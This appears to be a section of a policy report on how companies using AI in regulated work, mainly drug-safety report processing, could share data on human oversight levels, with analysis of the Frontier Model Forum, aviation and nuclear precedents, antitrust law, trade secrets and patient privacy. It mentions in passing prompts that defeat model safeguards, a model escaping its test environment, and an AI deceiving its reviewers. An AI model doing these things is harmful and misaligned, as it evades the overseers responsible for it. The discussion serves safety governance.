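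A drug company might hesitate to let a competitor's staff watch its operations for three days. Reviewers from companies that sell different medicines, or retired experts, would pose less risk. The AI vendor might also offer to do the review, since it already deals with every company that uses its model.

The vendor should hear about faults quickly, because it can often fix them for every customer. According to Reed and colleagues, developers know their models' weaknesses but not how customers will use the models, and customers may never hear about those weaknesses, probably because suppliers keep them confidential. But a vendor that sells software by promising less checking has a reason to play down evidence that more is needed, so it would be a poor choice to run the whole exchange.

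### A members-only industry body

The Frontier Model Forum is a nonprofit whose members are six large AI developers: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 all its members signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), anything they share must belong to one of three categories:

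- Weaknesses in AI models, such as prompts that get around a model's safeguards.
- Threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to models or manipulate them.
- Capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with making biological weapons.

Oversight levels are not among them. The third category includes "model autonomy", but that refers to what a model could do without people, not how much people check its work. A company could closely supervise a very autonomous model.

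Only members of the Frontier Model Forum see the information shared through it, and they may use it only for listed purposes, such as improving safeguards, testing models and writing internal safety policies. The Forum has also set up legal and technical measures to protect intellectual property and comply with competition law. In return for sharing, members receive each other's findings. *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, a February 2026 update, gives as examples improved safety protocols and collections of prompts that defeat safeguards.

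Outsiders can't easily judge how well this works. The Forum reports "concrete safety and security improvements" at member companies but does not say how many items members shared or describe any particular fix. A commenter on an AI safety forum pointed out in *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* that the full agreement isn't public, so outsiders can't tell whether or how the Forum would enforce it.

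The limits on use are worth copying, but they would be hard to apply to oversight levels. An AI developer told about a prompt that defeats safeguards would most obviously use the information to fix the weakness, whereas a drug company told that a rival safely checks only a tenth of its reports would most obviously use it to save money by checking fewer of its own. It could call that reduction a safety policy, and nobody could easily show otherwise. A rule that members may use disclosures only to design their own trials would at least forbid the worst use, which is to reduce oversight without running a trial.

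A members-only body can exclude free-riders, but it also excludes companies that never had the chance to join. If the largest firms set it up, they may leave out the small companies that most need others' evidence. The Forum says it intends to try sharing with non-members, starting with other developers of the most advanced AI.

Members may also say too little. The Forum warns that sharing quickly loses its value when participants fear penalties, lawsuits or losing ground to competitors. It advises against making participation trigger a duty to report to a regulator, since companies would then hold back. It also wants voluntary channels to handle near misses too minor for formal incident reports, which would include most of the errors that reviewers catch under full checking.

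Companies can also talk to each other without any formal body. On 15 September 2026 Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, said that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on AI safety for several weeks (Claims Journal, *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety*, 2026). He said they needed no antitrust waiver, but others dispute this. The other two companies did not immediately comment.

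The report contains almost nothing about the content of these talks. It does not describe what information the companies exchange, who else can see it or what they may do with it, and it does not mention oversight levels. The talks may cover matters outside the Forum's three categories, since all three companies are already members, but this is a guess.

Airlines are a weaker precedent for competitors helping each other with safety than Lehane's comparison suggests. In ASRS and ASIAS, NASA and MITRE act as intermediaries and remove the airlines' names, whereas three AI companies in direct talks know who said what. Direct talks are fast and allow follow-up questions, but outsiders cannot learn from the results, and a company that admits a failure is admitting it to competitors who want its customers.

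### How far aviation and nuclear experience carries over

Aviation and nuclear power are encouraging examples partly because companies there lose little by sharing. Airlines compete on fares and routes, but one airline's warning about a confusing taxiway does not help another undercut it. When nuclear operators founded INPO, most of them sold electricity in separate territories at regulated prices, so they could teach each other to run reactors more safely without losing customers to one another.

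A company that discloses its level of human oversight also discloses something about its costs. The amount of spare fuel an airline carries is similar. Carrying less is cheaper, and every airline would like to know how little the others have managed with. Regulators set a legal minimum for spare fuel instead of leaving airlines to decide the amount by sharing their figures.

The comparison with aviation therefore fits some parts of a disclosure better than others. The entry about the discharge letter that the AI could not read resembles a pilot's report of a near miss, because it helps others avoid harm but saves them hardly any money. The entry about checking 50 of the 200 or so reports marked serious is closer to the fuel example. Aviation gives good reason to expect companies to share the first kind of entry through an intermediary, but much less reason to expect them to share the second.

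Who should receive the disclosure also depends on the industry. The comparison with nuclear operators roughly holds for companies that make different medicines, but it mostly fails for contractors and driverless taxi companies that compete on the cost of human supervision.

Volume is another difference. NASA receives thousands of reports a month, which makes any one airline's report hard to identify and lets analysts look for patterns. Six drug companies might make fifteen serious errors a year between them. Analysts could study each error in detail but would find it much harder to hide which company made it.

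Outside pressure also keeps the nuclear scheme going. Operators know that another severe accident anywhere could turn the public against all of them, and their insurer charges them more if they are rated poorly. Drug companies that use AI to process reports have no comparable insurer and are probably less afraid of being blamed for each other's mistakes. Driverless taxi companies are more like nuclear operators in both respects, and an insurer could reasonably ask them how many cars each supervisor watches.

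Finally, aviation has more time to use what it learns. An airline may fly the same type of aircraft for twenty years, so a lesson about it stays useful. If a vendor replaces its AI model every six months, a warning about the old version may arrive after everyone has stopped using it. An exchange for AI oversight would need to work within days, like NASA's first screening, rather than on INPO's two-year cycle.

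### Which channel for which information

The hypothetical company can share different parts of its disclosure through different channels. It could publish its method for planting errors, report the discharge-letter failure to an intermediary the same week, and present its full evidence to the FDA when it wants to reduce checking further.

Companies might not have to build new institutions for these disclosures. Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, argued before a US House committee that strengthening existing channels is faster and more effective than creating new ones (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). In drug safety, DIA's AI Consortium would be a reasonable host for work on common definitions. Companies might be less willing to describe their failures there with regulators present, so reports of failures would need to go through a separate intermediary that removes names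 first.

The table reflects how much each kind of information helps others, how much the company loses by revealing it, and how quickly others need it. It is a judgement based on comparable schemes, since nobody has tested these channels for sharing oversight levels.

| Information | Channel | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions, templates and methods for planting errors | Publication | Useful to everyone, and costs the company little |
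| A dangerous fault in a particular model version | Trusted intermediary, and the vendor at the same time | Has to reach every user within days; the vendor can often fix it |
| Causes of failed reductions and rollbacks | Trusted intermediary, which publishes them without names | Others can test for the same cause without knowing whose failure it was |
| Numbers of cases and serious errors | Trusted intermediary, which returns combined totals | Pooling needs complete figures, including from companies that found errors |
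| The current oversight level and the evidence for it | Trusted intermediary, for contributors only | Helps rivals cut costs, so companies will want something in return |
| Catch rates | Trusted intermediary, with visits by outside reviewers where possible | Companies have a reason to test themselves gently |
| Full evidence for moving to a lower level | Regulator's programme | The regulator has to accept the result, and competitors don't need the company's name |
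| Ways to trick the AI into hiding or misfiling cases | Members-only body, and the vendor | Publication would help attackers |
| Costs, staff numbers and planned reductions | None | Other companies don't need them to judge safety, and rivals could use them to coordinate |

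## Keeping the exchange within competition law

Competition law can still apply to an exchange that leaves out company names. Rivals can break the law by sharing information through an intermediary as well as directly, and a company's oversight level is partly information about its costs. The exchange could therefore help companies avoid dangerous errors but also make it easier for them to compete less on price.

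### How US courts judge an exchange between rivals

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against collusion, prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts apply it only to unreasonable restraints, and Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains the two tests they use. Agreements to fix prices, divide up a market, rig bids or limit output are illegal per se, which means a court will not consider arguments about their good effects. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

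An exchange of information normally falls under the rule of reason, as the Supreme Court held in United States v. United States Gypsum in 1978. But it can be evidence that the companies secretly agreed on prices, and that agreement would be illegal per se.

Section 1 requires an agreement, so it does not cover a company that acts alone, such as the invented drug company if it publishes its disclosure without any understanding with its rivals. But a promise among six companies to send each other figures every quarter is an agreement, and a court can examine its effects.

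Todd v. Exxon, a 2001 decision of the federal appeals court in New York, is a leading case on such exchanges. An Exxon employee sued fourteen oil and petrochemical companies that exchanged data on the pay of their managers, professionals and technical staff. Together the companies employed 80 to 90% of such staff in the industry. The employee did not have to show that the companies had agreed on salaries, because she claimed that the exchange itself kept pay down.

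The court looked at the structure of the market and at the data. When a few companies dominate a market, each can more easily adjust to what the others do, so exchanging information is more likely to harm competition. The pay data were current and included budgets for future salaries, which reveal more about a company's plans than old figures do. A consultant combined the companies' figures, but some of the results covered as few as three companies. The companies met to discuss the results, which employees could not see or use to bargain. The court allowed the lawsuit to continue but did not decide whether the companies had broken the law.

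The case is relevant to sharing oversight levels because companies that hardly compete for patients, since they make different medicines, may still compete to hire the same drug-safety reviewers. If each tells the others how many reviewers it will need next year, they all learn how hard they will have to compete on pay. Selling different products is a good answer to concerns about prices, but it doesn't address this concern about pay.

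If an exchange looks harmful, the companies can point to its benefits. A contractor that misses fewer serious cases provides a better service, and a court can count that in favour of the exchange. But a plaintiff can reply that a less revealing exchange would have done as much good, so the companies need a reason for sharing each piece of information. They could easily justify sharing a catch rate but would find it hard to justify sharing a staffing budget.

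### Pooled data and pricing software

Recent rulings on pricing software are relevant because some of this software works rather like a trusted intermediary, collecting data from competing hotels or landlords and recommending a price to each. According to Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026), two federal appeals courts have ruled on claims about such software, and both decisions depended on whether the software pooled competitors' non-public information.

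In August 2025, in Gibson v. Cendyn, the appeals court for the western states rejected a claim against Las Vegas hotels that used the same software, which did not pass one hotel's confidential data to another. In July 2026 the appeals court in Philadelphia revived Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars, a lawsuit against casino hotels that had allegedly fed confidential pricing data into shared software. Mayer Brown calls this a bright line, with a large grey zone for tools that mix a customer's own data with data from the wider market. The line determines whether a claim can go ahead, and a hotel facing such a claim may still win at trial.

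Both cases concern prices, which an exchange of oversight levels would leave out. But similar reasoning could apply to an AI vendor that collects error rates and staffing data from competing contractors and tells each of them how much to check. Checking may be a large part of a contractor's costs, so if all of them follow the recommendation, their costs and perhaps their prices will move together. Enforcers are unlikely to excuse this just because the advice came from a program. Daniel Glad, an official in the antitrust division of the US Department of Justice (DOJ), said in May 2026 that "software cannot launder collusion".

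Competition law limits what an intermediary can safely recommend. "Test whether your AI reads attachments" is low-risk advice because each company still decides for itself how much to check. "Reduce checking to 20%" is much riskier because it gives rivals a common figure to follow.

### The stricter European approach

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union covers agreements between companies and also "concerted practices", in which companies knowingly cooperate instead of competing, without reaching an agreement. The European Commission's 2023 horizontal guidelines, which deal with cooperation between competitors, explain how Article 101 applies to exchanges of information. Some exchanges restrict competition "by object", so the Commission does not have to prove that they affected the market. These include exchanges about intended prices, current and future production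 capacity, and intended commercial strategy.

A single disclosure of sensitive information by one company at one meeting may be enough to break these rules. The Commission will presume that competitors who received the information and stayed in the market took it into account. To avoid this presumption, a company that receives such information has to object clearly or report the disclosure to the authorities. In the US, a plaintiff would have to prove an agreement and, if it was only to exchange information, show that it harmed competition.

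In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice considered a case in which Portuguese banks had told each other about their loan terms. It held that exchanging information about intended changes to those terms could restrict competition by object, even without an agreement on price. A bank that tells its competitors when it will stop reviewing small loans by hand is disclosing a future change that affects its costs, though not a loan term, and its lawyers would probably advise against it.

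The guidelines allow some pooling of data. An exchange of aggregated data is much less likely to restrict competition if nobody can recognise one company's figures in it. The guidelines set no fixed age after which data stop raising competition concerns. Companies can also give the raw data to an independent third party or a "clean team", a small group with no role in commercial decisions. If an exchange does restrict competition, they can still defend it by showing that it brings real improvements, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, goes no further than necessary and does not eliminate competition.

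The European Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, so it would be wise for an exchange with members on both sides of the Atlantic to apply the European rules to all of them.

### What an oversight level reveals

The number of reviewers per case reveals the cost of checking because people are the main expense. Suppose a contractor processes 500 reports a week, each check takes 20 minutes, and a reviewer costs $45 an hour, so each check costs $15. The contractor then cuts its checks from all 500 reports to 350, the number the invented drug company now checks.

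| Reports checked a week | Reviewers' hours | Weekly cost | Cost per report processed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 167 | $7,500 | $15.00 |
| 350 | 117 | $5,250 | $10.50 |

A competing contractor employs reviewers too, so it already knows roughly what they cost and how long a check takes. Once it learns a rival's oversight level, it can estimate that the rival now spends about $4.50 less on each report. It might respond by cutting its own costs, which would be good for customers. But uncertainty about rivals' costs helps keep prices down, and a contractor that learns its rival still checks everything might decide it has no need to lower its price.

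A reader can work out this information from the weekly volume and the number of reports checked in the invented company's completed disclosure, even though the disclosure omits costs and staff numbers. Other companies could instead receive the range "between half and three quarters", without the weekly volume. The intermediary would still need the exact numbers to calculate an upper bound on the error rate.

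A company's plans to reduce oversight reveal its strategy. If one contractor tells another that it will halve its checking in March, the other learns when its rival will be able to afford to lower its price. The other could also offer to hold off on reducing its own checking if its rival does the same, which would bring the two close to an illegal agreement. Plans have no results yet, so they are nearly useless for judging safety, and companies lose very little by keeping them out of the exchange entirely.

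Reporting a past result leaves each company free to respond in its own way. If one company says it checked 39,000 reports and found no serious errors, another may decide to check less, and a third may decide the evidence is too weak. If the companies then agree that 70% is the right level for all of them, they are making a joint decision instead of each deciding separately.

### Lower, middle and higher risk

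The table ranks the fields of a disclosure by antitrust risk, using the factors from Todd v. Exxon and the European guidelines. No court or agency has ruled on an exchange of oversight levels, so the ranking is a matter of judgement.

| Field | Risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Task, worst consequence of an error, definition of a serious error | Lower | Describes the work, not the company's costs or plans |
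| Causes of errors, rollbacks and failed attempts | Lower | Helps others avoid harm, and is little help in setting a price |
| Catch rate and how the company measured it | Lower | Describes the quality of past checking |
| Past serious errors and total cases checked | Lower | Old results reveal little about the company's next move |
| Model and version | Lower | Reveals the supplier, but not the price or terms |
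| Weekly number of cases and type of customer | Middle | Shows output, and whether the company is gaining or losing business |
| Past oversight levels and time spent at each | Middle | Allows an estimate of former costs |
| Rollback triggers in force | Middle | Helps rivals predict when the company's costs will rise |
| Current oversight level, combined across companies | Middle | Shows the industry's usual costs, but not any one company's |
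| Current oversight level of a named company | Higher | Allows an estimate of its present costs |
| Reviewers or minutes per case, staff numbers, pay | Higher | Reveals costs directly, and could affect competition for staff |
| Planned reductions and their dates | Higher | Reveals strategy, and has almost no safety value |
| Prices, bids and customers' names | Higher | Useful for collusion and irrelevant to safety |

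The same field can be riskier in one market than in another. The risk is high for driverless taxis, because a city may have only two or three operators and each may compete on how many cars one person can supervise. Among twenty makers of unrelated medicines, a named company's current level would probably belong in the middle group.

Fields can also become riskier when combined. A past oversight level and a weekly number of cases are each fairly harmless, but anyone with both can work out how much work the reviewers did. If the level hasn't changed since, they can also work out the present workload. A lawyer who approves the fields one at a time could easily miss this.

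### The guidance US companies have

The most useful official guidance for a safety exchange is a 2014 policy statement on cybersecurity from the DOJ and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the two federal antitrust agencies. The agencies said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, the statement covers technical information such as threat signatures and defensive measures, as opposed to prices, costs, output, customers and strategic plans. By analogy, a warning that version 2.0 of a model cannot read attachments should be fairly safe to share. The statement gives much less support for sharing a company's current level of human oversight.

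For information closer to costs, companies once had a more exact guide. Statement 6 of the agencies' 1996 healthcare guidelines described surveys of prices and costs that they would not normally challenge:

- A third party had to run the survey.
- The data had to be more than three months old.
- At least five providers had to contribute to each statistic.
- No provider could account for more than 25% of a statistic.
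- Nobody could be able to identify a provider's own figures from the results.

A pool of six equal companies could have met these conditions, since each would contribute about 17% of the cases. It would have failed them if one company supplied 1,000 of the 3,000 weekly cases (33%), or if two companies left.

The agencies withdrew Statement 6 in 2023. In December 2024 they also withdrew their 2000 general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which had their own safety zones. One antitrust expert surveyed for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) says lawyers relied on Statement 6 well beyond healthcare and wants the agencies to revive it.

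The agencies opened an inquiry into replacement guidelines in February 2026 and closed comments in May. They had issued no replacement by July, according to *The “Safety” Cartel*, an aicentral blog post critical of cooperation between AI developers. In September, the DOJ was reportedly considering new guidance on AI safety. Some antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) were still calling for guidance in November.

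Losing a safe harbour doesn't make an exchange illegal. A survey that met the terms of Statement 6 would have much the same effect on competition now as it would have had in 2022, and the rule of reason still applies. But companies can no longer rely on meeting a published threshold to avoid a challenge from the agencies, so a cautious lawyer has more reason to refuse to approve an exchange.

### The 2026 dispute over an exemption

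AI developers and officials have spent much of 2026 arguing about whether cooperation on safety needs an exemption from antitrust law. The argument is about companies that build the most advanced models, not the drug companies or banks that use them. But the proposed exemption is not limited to developers, and any new guidance could also apply to others.

In an essay on 12 September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on the industry to slow the development of more capable AI until safety research catches up. Holland & Knight report that he wrote that some useful forms of coordination "will require government support" and mentioned government mediation or antitrust waivers in a footnote. PYMNTS describes him as requesting a narrow waiver that would let developers coordinate on safety measures. Three days later, OpenAI's Chris Lehane said his company's safety talks with Anthropic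 and Google needed no waiver. The two positions are compatible if the talks were only about safety information, since Amodei was also proposing limits on development.

The request may have grown since then. Koenig (2026) reported on 7 October, in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown.

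Congress was already considering an exemption before Amodei's essay. In June Representative Bob Latta proposed one in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). The Congressional Record for 13 July contains a nearly identical amendment from Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks to the annual defence bill. Their amendment would let companies exchange information in good faith about listed AI security risks. Companies could also coordinate a delay in developing or releasing AI if they first notified the Attorney General in writing.

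The amendment's fate is not entirely clear. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported in September that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the bill earlier in the year. The headline describes only an attempt, which suggests that the exemption had been dropped by then. Congressional leaders could in principle have put it back, because they had still not released the final defence bill in early December (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). Banks and Schiff introduced a separate bill on 23 July. A related House bill went to the Judiciary Committee the same day, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 9914 (119th) Legislative Design*.

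Current and former antitrust officials were mostly unenthusiastic about an exemption. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that large companies could use the two to keep out smaller rivals. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC before him, argued that existing laws deal with dangerous products and contain no exception for AI. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the DOJ's antitrust division, said that companies don't have to coordinate to make safe products, and that antitrust law does not prohibit legitimate work together on safety. The division's current head, Stanley Woodward, also thought existing law was sufficient, and said that any leading AI developer with a concern "would get a meeting".

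These replies don't fully answer the companies' worry, because the agencies are not the only ones who can sue. Private plaintiffs can claim three times their losses, and states can bring their own cases. According to the commentary on Mondaq, agency guidance may persuade a court but controls only the agency's own actions. Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, support the bill because they think it would stop antitrust law from deterring legitimate cooperation. Gail Slater, another former head of the DOJ's antitrust division, also supports it, according to the Office of Senator Jim Banks. She acknowledges that information sharing between rivals can harm competition but considers the exemption well designed.

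Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request for an exemption a ruse. One of the Chamber's experts is milder, noting that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Most of that panel opposed a formal exemption but saw value in guidance. The Chamber, a business lobby, chose the experts and published their answers without names, so the panel is a useful collection of arguments but weak evidence of what antitrust lawyers in general believe.

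The amendment itself would probably do little to protect an exchange of oversight levels. Drug companies and banks could use it, but only for the listed risks, such as AI that helps people build weapons, disrupts critical infrastructure or substantially reduces people's ability to oversee it. The amendment might cover an AI that deceives its reviewers, but almost certainly not one that misreads a discharge letter. It also does not protect exchanges of cost information, so it would not cover sharing the number of reviewers per case.

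The companies would also have to prove that they acted in good faith and that no more than an insubstantial part of the information served any other purpose. The second would be difficult to prove for an oversight level, since a company can use the same figure both to improve safety and to save money. The companies would still depend on the ordinary law for most of what they want to exchange.

### Sharing results and agreeing to slow down

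Sharing safety results is different from agreeing to slow development. If one AI developer tells another how a model escaped its test environment, both can fix the weakness and keep competing. If they agree that neither will release a new model before June, customers lose the chance to buy a better product sooner. A court could treat that agreement as a limit on output and hold it illegal per se. Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent a coordinated pause.

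In regulated work, the equivalent of a slowdown is an agreement about when or how far companies will reduce human oversight. Suppose six contractors agree to check at least half of their cases until 2028. They may sincerely believe this protects patients, but it also removes the risk that one of them finds a safe way to check less and cuts its price. An agreement on a maximum would be just as troubling, because a contractor could no longer win customers by checking more carefully than its rivals.

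The Supreme Court considered a safety argument of this kind in National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States in 1978. The society prohibited its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that low bids would lead to careless work and unsafe buildings. The Court refused to accept that competition itself was the danger, since Congress had already decided in favour of it. Contractors would be making almost the same argument if they defended a common minimum of checking by saying that price competition makes companies check too little.

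An industry can still have a minimum level of human oversight. A regulator can set one, as aviation regulators do for spare fuel, and companies can give the regulator evidence about what the level should be. An open standards body could also set one, and one of the Chamber's experts thinks such a body could handle AI safety within the current law. It would have to let small companies and customers take part, since a standard written by the largest contractors could easily suit only them.

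A company can also decide alone to keep checking everything, or to wait a year before reducing oversight, and can announce that decision publicly. It should be more careful about announcing what it will do if its competitors do the same, because such an announcement is of little use to customers and sounds a lot like an offer to those competitors.

### Safeguards for an exchange

An exchange should begin with a written purpose and a fixed list of data fields. If the purpose is to find dangerous faults and estimate error rates, the exchange doesn't need data on pay, prices or business plans. The list also protects the companies later, because they can show why they needed each item. Membership should be open on fair terms, or small companies may complain that the largest ones are keeping safety information from them.

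The companies should send their figures to an intermediary, not to each other. The intermediary should publish only combined figures, and the old thresholds from Statement 6 are still a sensible guide to how many companies each figure should cover. A safe average can hide one company's dangerous error rate, but the intermediary can reduce this problem by privately telling that company that its rate is far above the average.

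Delay is useful for oversight levels but harmful for urgent warnings. The intermediary could wait at least three months before publishing combined levels. Little would be lost, because follow-up letters that expose errors can take that long to arrive. Data that affect prices may call for a longer delay. The DOJ's November 2025 settlement with RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, allowed the company to train its models on non-public rental data only if the data were at least twelve months old. A warning that a model cannot read attachments contains nothing that competitors could use to set prices, so the intermediary can send it the same day.

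If the companies meet, a competition lawyer should approve the agenda, attend the meeting and keep minutes. The lawyer's most important job is to stop the conversation if it moves from past failures to future plans. If someone mentions a planned reduction in oversight, the others should object at once, have the objection recorded, and leave if the discussion continues. In Europe, a company that stays and says nothing may have trouble proving later that it ignored what it heard. Engineers are less willing to talk when lawyers are present, so detailed discussions of failures may work better as separate interviews with the intermediary.

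Each company then has to decide for itself how much to check. Before each reduction, it should write down its reasons and its own evidence, including how many cases it used. If several companies reduce checking in the same month after reading the same report, these records would help show that they didn't agree to do so. The people who set prices, prepare bids or decide on pay should not see other companies' disclosures. The Schiff and Banks amendment contains a similar condition that a company receiving information must have reasonable internal controls on using it for other purposes.

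Companies that also run joint research may get some protection from the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. If they notify the DOJ and the FTC of the project, private plaintiffs can generally recover only their actual losses instead of three times that amount, and courts must apply the rule of reason. Holland & Knight considers this only partial protection. The Act does not cover exchanges of cost information that the research doesn't reasonably require, so it would suit a joint test of an AI model better than a regular exchange of oversight levels.

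The companies can ask the DOJ for a business review letter, which says whether the DOJ currently intends to challenge what they propose to do. The procedure covers only proposed conduct, so the companies have to apply before they exchange anything. A favourable letter does not stop private lawsuits, and the DOJ can change its mind if the facts turn out to be different. The DOJ normally publishes the request and its answer. This is partly an advantage for an exchange with no precedent, because companies in other regulated fields could read the letter and copy the design.

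## Protecting trade secrets, personal data and the company's legal position

Even if the Department of Justice has no objection to an exchange, a disclosure can harm the company that writes it. It can give away a trade secret, breach a contract with a supplier, identify a patient, or provide evidence to someone who is suing the company. Companies can guard against each of these risks, but most safeguards remove information that readers could have used.

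### Trade secrets

US federal law protects business information as a trade secret if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret and it has economic value because others don't know it. The EU's 2016 trade secrets directive sets much the same conditions. Both could cover the invented drug company's prompts and its set of planted errors. They could arguably also cover its oversight level, since a competing contractor could save money by learning how little checking had proved safe.

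A company loses its right to a trade secret if it reveals the secret to people with no duty to keep it confidential. The US Supreme Court said this in Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto (1984), a case about health and safety data that Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency about its pesticides. The Court also accepted that such data could be a trade secret. If the drug company emails its disclosure to five competitors without a confidentiality agreement, it probably can't stop them from using it later.

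A confidentiality agreement creates that duty. Recipients promise to keep the information secret, show it only to staff who need it, and use it only for a stated purpose, such as designing their own trials. The agreement also helps the owner show that it took reasonable measures. The owner can sue a recipient who leaks the secret, but may have no claim against a stranger who had no reason to know about the leak. A lawsuit also can't restore secrecy once the information is widely known.

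An agreement is also hard to enforce against a manager who merely remembers a rival's oversight level, because the rival would struggle to prove that he used it.

Confidentiality makes a disclosure less useful because recipients can't pass it on. A company that learns of a dangerous fault may need to warn a contractor that processes its reports, so the agreement should let recipients share urgent safety warnings more widely than other information. Such warnings are rarely valuable as secrets, so the disclosing company would lose little.

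### Suppliers' contracts and the AI Act

The company's software licence may still prevent it from revealing that fault. Some licences forbid customers to publish performance tests without the supplier's consent. People in the industry call these terms DeWitt clauses, after David DeWitt, a computer scientist whose database tests in the early 1980s showed Oracle's product performing poorly. Other suppliers allow publication only if the customer reveals everything needed to repeat the test, which a drug company can't do if its test cases are real patients' reports.

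A group of AI developers argued for similar limits in *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code*, a response to a draft EU code of practice. They said test results are likely to include trade secrets. They wanted to give a general statement about testing instead of describing every test and result, and they did not want outside assessors to be able to publish results. They were negotiating their own obligations, but their position suggests how a supplier's lawyers might respond to a customer who wants to publish an error rate.

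Leaving out the model's name might satisfy the supplier, but it would make the evidence much less useful. An intermediary could instead keep the name private and send the disclosure only to companies that already use the same version of the model. Even this may need the supplier's consent. The best time to ask is before signing the contract, when the supplier still wants the sale.

The EU's AI Act gives some companies a right to information from their suppliers, but no right to pass it on. Article 25(4) requires a company that provides a high-risk AI system to have written agreements with its component suppliers that specify the information and technical access the company needs to comply with the Act. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model.

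Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, explains how this duty might work without exposing suppliers' secrets, which one of the Act's recitals says it should not do. He thinks a supplier can refuse a request that isn't necessary for a specific legal obligation. He suggests three routes:

- The supplier publishes general information, such as what the component is for.
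- It shares performance results and test procedures with individual customers, under confidentiality agreements where necessary.
- It sends the most sensitive information, such as security weaknesses, to a regulator or a trusted third party instead of the customer.

Schnurr acknowledges that Article 25(4) does not currently provide a legal basis of its own for the third route. His paper belongs to a series that had support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft, which may benefit from narrow duties for suppliers.

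Article 25 covers what a supplier tells its customer, and Article 78 requires authorities to keep business information confidential when they obtain it under the Act. Neither protects an oversight level that a company voluntarily shares with competitors. The rules could still restrict a disclosure if the company's evidence includes test results that its supplier gave it in confidence. The EU's AI Office may recommend voluntary contract terms for Article 25(4), and a standard permission to report faults to an intermediary would be a useful addition.

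### Personal data in error examples

Another company can learn more from one example of an error than from a count of errors, because it can test its own AI on the same case. But in drug safety, each example is a report about a sick person, so sharing it could expose personal data.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation sets stricter conditions for health data than for most personal data. It still covers a report with the patient's name removed if someone could reasonably work out who the patient is. The US health privacy law, HIPAA, covers hospitals, insurers and their contractors. Drug companies mostly fall outside it, but its de-identification standard is a convenient guide. The simpler of the standard's two methods is to remove eighteen kinds of identifier, including names, all dates except the year, and most places smaller than a state.

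A few ordinary details can identify someone even without a name. Suppose 40,000 people in a country take a certain medicine, and 1 in 1,000 of them, or 40 people, go into hospital with a slow heart rate. If half are women, a fifth of the women are in their seventies, and a tenth of those live in one region, the expected number who fit every detail is 0.4. A report that gives the reaction, sex, age group and region will therefore usually describe only one person. About four people would fit if the report left out the region, and about twenty if it also left out the age group.

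An interval such as "seven weeks later" can easily replace two dates, because a reader rarely needs the date of a report but may need to know how long an error stayed hidden. Exact wording is harder to replace. If an AI misreads a sentence because of an odd abbreviation next to a doctor's name, removing the name may also remove the cause of the error.

A company can get around this by inventing a report with the same feature. It should first run the invented report through its own AI. If the AI handles it correctly, the company has not reproduced the fault, and the example would falsely reassure others. Building a good example may take several attempts, and the company may never find out which feature caused some errors.

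Removing every identifier from a report also makes it impossible to add information that arrives later, such as a follow-up letter. US rules on reporting medical errors allow a de-identified record to carry a code if the code isn't derived from information about the provider or reporter and nobody can translate it back to them (Code of Federal Regulations, 2008). The organisation that holds the record can't use the code for anything else or reveal how it works. An exchange could use the same system to match a letter to the right report three months later.

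Reviewers also have privacy interests. A two-person team's catch rate is close to a performance review of those two employees, so a small company should combine data from several months or teams before sharing its catch rate.

### Plaintiffs and inspectors

Suppose a patient sues the invented drug company, claiming that it noticed a new danger too late. The company's disclosure calls its first reduction in checking "premature". In a US court, the patient's lawyer could generally use this against the company as its own statement.

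Staying silent protects a company less than it seems to, because a plaintiff in a US lawsuit can demand relevant documents whether or not the company has shared them. These would normally include its records of how much staff checked the AI's work. Disclosure mainly makes this evidence easier to find, though it may also alert people who would not otherwise have sued. That is a real risk, but a smaller one than if disclosure created new evidence.

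Under US federal rules, a plaintiff generally can't use a later safety improvement to prove that the defendant was negligent. The company could therefore report its return to full checking fairly safely, but not its earlier decision to check less.

A lawyer's advice about an incident is normally privileged, which means the company can refuse to hand it over. The company will usually lose that privilege if it shares the advice with competitors. The facts are not privileged, so telling a lawyer how many reports staff checked doesn't keep the number secret.

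Pooled figures can also be used against a company in court. If an exchange reports that most companies check at least 80% of similar cases, a plaintiff can ask why the defendant checked only half. A defendant that checked more than its peers could cite the same figure in its defence. Either comparison is fair only if the companies do similar work, which a jury may find hard to judge.

An inspector would read the same disclosure to see whether the company had reported the side effect on time. Companies in the EU have 15 days to report a serious suspected side effect, and the FDA sets the same limit for serious side effects that the medicine's label does not mention. The invented company had probably missed its deadline by the time it learned of the hospital admission. An inspector might also want to know who approved the reduction and whether the company went back through the other unchecked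 reports.

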